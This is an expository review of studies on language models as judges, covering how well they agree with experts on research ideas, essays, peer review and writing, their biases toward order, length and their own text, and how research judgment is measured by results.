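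Judging research is harder for both models and people. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between the experts. The model agreed with the experts less on soundness, where they also disagreed most with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found a similar result for GPT-5.5 using 50 expert judgments, but these covered only ten pairs of research reports, so the model's true agreement with experts could be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent.

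In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, and nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

| Task | Judge | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
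|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-5 | weighted kappa 0.95 | r = 0.95–0.97 |
| Research ideas | GPT-6 Astra | r = 0.59 | r = 0.57 |
| Research reports, in pairs | GPT-5.5 | 68% | 58% |
| Safety research proposals, in pairs | Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 77% |
| Student essays | GLM-5.2 | weighted kappa 0.60 | weighted kappa 0.75 |

Reliably giving the majority's answer is enough to produce a lead like GPT-5.5's over the experts, so the lead doesn't mean that the model judged reports better than they did. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, similarly warns about comparing a judge with the average of several experts.

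A good overall score can also hide a specific weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed ten healthcare studies in which kappas between judges and human experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. But the review reports that Claude Opus 4.6's kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the concepts had been altered, and a hospital would want a judge mainly to catch errors of that kind.

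In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 model judges, matched 68.8 percent of their verdicts, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0 percent. The gap was small partly because people called 95 percent of the safety comparisons a tie. On a score that weights every type of verdict equally, Gemini's lead was much larger, at 49.4 to 28.3. The judges could also write reasons that fitted their own verdicts well even when people had reached the opposite verdict.

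### Order of presentation

Language models that judge two answers may favour one because of its place in the order, much as some models favour the last option in a moral dilemma. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave model judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases and Claude v1 in 24 percent. When the verdict changed with the order, both models usually favoured whichever answer came first.

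Some models now have very little position bias. When every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge picks each position half the time. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was off from half by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Rerunning Qwen wouldn't have exposed its bias, because it gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time.

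Low order bias on one task is a poor predictor of low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4 points on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it chose the second summary both times. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly unbiased on MT-Bench but had one of the most visible order effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges chose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw. In cases where Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, it identified the flaw in its explanation of the right answer 92 percent of the time. In most of these cases, then, it could evidently find the flaw but still chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

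Letting a model reason before it answers probably helps. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no order effects with reasoning switched on, though it tested them on multiple-choice and multi-document questions, not grading. Norman and colleagues disabled reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was off by 9.4 points. But several models in *Tampered ML* reasoned at length and still changed their verdicts.

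### Length and a judge's own text

Some early language models used as judges favored longer answers even when the added text was only repetition. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 rated the padded version higher in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9 percent.

In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no bias toward longer answers in model judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they caution that they used only one prompt and one measure. Mikhailov and colleagues compared model judges with people on the same pairs of answers, which is a better test because longer answers are sometimes better. Ten of their 12 judges favoured longer answers more often than people did. Most of those judges were older models, so the bias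 may have shrunk since, but it is too early to say it has gone.

A model's preference for its own text is harder to measure, because a strong model may pick its own answers just because they are good. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude v1's answers won about 25 points more often when Claude v1 was the judge. They thought their data were too limited to call this self-preference.

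*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for answer quality by comparing the ranks that different judges give to the same answer. Suppose a model ranks its own answers 1.8 on average, and other judges rank the same answers 2.6. Differences in quality can't explain the gap of 0.8. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks at judges that favour models from their own family. In PRIMEAPE, nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model showed this preference, most of all for naturalness and overall quality. Those are also the criteria on which a judge could most easily mistake a familiar style for merit.

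Most of the corrections are simple. Zheng and colleagues had the judge make every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also suggests adjusting for length and letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. To avoid self-preference, an organisation can use a judge from a different family than the models it is testing.

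Adding more judges does not always help, because a majority vote cannot correct errors that most of the judges share. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, slightly below the best judge alone.

### Student essays

Rangel and Davalos had 22 models grade essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Testing companies usually want a weighted kappa of at least 0.70 with human raters before they use automated scores. None of the 18 open models reached that on the full set of 1,000 essays. GLM-5.2 scored highest among them at 0.60, and Gemma 4 31B was statistically tied with it, though it is about a twenty-fourth of the size. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75, equal to the agreement between human raters, but it graded only 50 essays, so its true score could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

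All the open models clustered their marks in the middle of the scale. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 to 97 percent of essays, while people did so for 85 percent. Essays that people gave a 6 averaged 4.0 from the models, and those that people gave a 1 averaged 2.15. Students in the middle would hardly notice the difference, but the strongest writers would lose two marks and the weakest might not get help. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite with moral scenarios, pushing ratings towards the ends of the scale, so no general rule that models exaggerate or hedge would correct both.

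The models' marks were also less closely related to length than people's were. The rank correlation between length and mark was 0.73 for people and 0.42 for the typical model. A formula that used only the word count, adjusted on 100 human-marked essays, reached a kappa of 0.69 with the human marks, higher than any open model reached without adjustment.

Combining length with the average mark from the three best models worked better still. In one run, the formula was

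score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model mark) + 1.39 × ln(number of words).

The researchers then used the human-marked essays to set the lowest score for each mark. A 610-word essay that all three models had given a 3 came out at about 3.7, which fell in the band for a 4, one below the human mark of 5. Across repeated trials, the method reached a kappa of 0.76 on essays that hadn't been used for the adjustment, which is about the level of agreement between human raters.

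Adjusting for length improves agreement with human raters, but it may not improve the grading. Longer essays may score higher because good writers have more to say, or because tired raters reward length itself. If raters are rewarding length, the formula reproduces their bias, and students who found out could raise their marks by padding. Rangel and Davalos recognise this and advise against using length for decisions that matter to students. The adjustment also has to be fitted locally, since it carried over poorly to essays about car-free cities, which were longer than the rest, and made their marks worse. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) likewise finds that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

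### Peer review

In peer review, other scientists advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper. Their advice is an unreliable standard for judging a model. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A model that perfectly predicted one committee's decisions would still often disagree with the other.

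Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore looked at individual criticisms instead. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, along with the original human reviews, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each one was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence.

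| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was statistically significant.

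That lead is less impressive given the number of criticisms in each review. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. The limit seems more likely to have helped the models, since a reviewer restricted to five criticisms will leave out minor points such as typos, though the researchers call it a stricter bar for AI. The top-rated humans received about twice as many fully positive ratings in total as GPT-5.2 (544 against 259). When the researchers compared whole reviews, GPT-5.2's was at least as good as the top-rated human's 49 percent of the time.

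The ratings show why a single measure of agreement can mislead. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8 percent of the time on whether it was correct, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. The scientists called most criticisms correct, so chance would have produced about 80 percent agreement. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided ratings, was 0.82.

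Using several AI reviewers would narrow the range of opinion. When criticisms from two AI reviewers were paired, 21 percent of the pairs matched, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. Together, the three models commented on the same part of the paper as 83 percent of the human criticisms did, but they raised only 46 percent of the human objections. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel would probably catch real problems that the panel missed, but replacing the panel with AI reviewers would lose many of the objections that humans raise.

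Scientists who have received AI reviews seem to like them. The AAAI-26 conference provided one for each of the 22,977 papers in its main track, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports from 5,834 survey responses that people preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This fits Kim's results if the typical conference review is closer in quality to the lowest-rated human's than to the best. The survey doesn't show that a model should decide what to publish, because a review can list many faults and still recommend acceptance, and the title of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) suggests that models are reluctant to reject papers.

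### Creative writing and expert taste

A story has no solution to check and seldom comes with a scoring guide, so grading it depends mostly on taste. The usual benchmarks are poor evidence of how well models match human taste. MT-Bench includes writing tasks, such as a travel post about Hawaii, but its human judges were mostly graduate students, not editors or novelists. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, which covers creative writing among other subjects, but its labels reflect objective correctness instead of aesthetic preference. In PRIMEAPE, the best judge scored 58.5 when judging which answer was more relevant, but only 40.2 when judging which sounded more human.

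Lay readers and experts can also disagree strongly about other kinds of writing. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how experts, online workers and two models rated summaries. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, the online workers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict (an alpha of −0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while Gemma 3 reached 0.65. The exception was fluency, on which both models and the online workers disagreed with the experts, who gave higher marks than the models did.

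Replies to people in distress are closer to creative writing, because tone matters so much. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the reliability of experts and tended to be less reliable on the same aspects of a reply as they were. Online workers agreed with the experts much less than Gemini did. *What Users Cannot See* also found that the average lay rating of how soothing a reply was had a kappa of 0.53 with the experts' average, compared with 0.80 between two experts.

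On these tasks, models were closer to experts than to ordinary readers. That would be more useful for teaching writing than for predicting what will sell. The pattern may not hold for fiction, because summaries and supportive messages have a practical purpose that experts can agree on, while two good editors may want different things from the same story. Blind ratings by the public wouldn't settle the question, since lay readers of advice may have rewarded length and a pleasant tone.

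### Choosing experiments

All of these studies score a judge by its agreement with people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead measures research judgment by its results. It has eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. On each task, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each model or expert had the same 40 hours on one high-end chip, and a program scored the final result on data they never saw.

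Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the standard for judging the models. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the computing that the best experts did. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks. The comparison somewhat favored the experts, because the model's figure averages six runs per task and the human figure is the best attempt. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December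 2025.

The experts were still better at some parts of the work. The strongest ones measured how much a result varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any entry from the models or the experts. The tasks also came with quick, clear scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version.

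### Results and agreement as standards

TasteVal and TASTE both test research judgment, but Claude models beat the experts on one and fell well short on the other. The tasks and some of the models differ. The scoring also matters, because an agreement score can't show that a judge is better than the people it is compared with.

If experts pick the more successful of two projects 80 percent of the time, a model that copies all their choices, including the mistakes, will agree with them on every pair and be right 80 percent of the time. A model that is always right will agree with the experts on only 80 percent of pairs, so it would rank below the copy in a test of agreement but above it in a test of results.

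Norman and colleagues' data show that two judges can agree with people about equally well but differ widely in how well they identify correct answers. On MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences as the answers, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges (0.47, against 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6). On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, its kappa was only 0.28, against 0.88 for Opus 4.6.

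Results aren't a neutral standard, because somebody has to choose which ones to measure. A school could judge its essay grader by whether high marks predict success at university, but the school would then be rewarding whatever universities reward. Often there are also no results to measure. Safety research is partly about risks from systems that don't exist yet, which is why Baig and colleagues relied on people's opinions.

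Before any discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. To improve these judgments, the team had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only the preferences the researchers felt strongly about. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68 percent. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.
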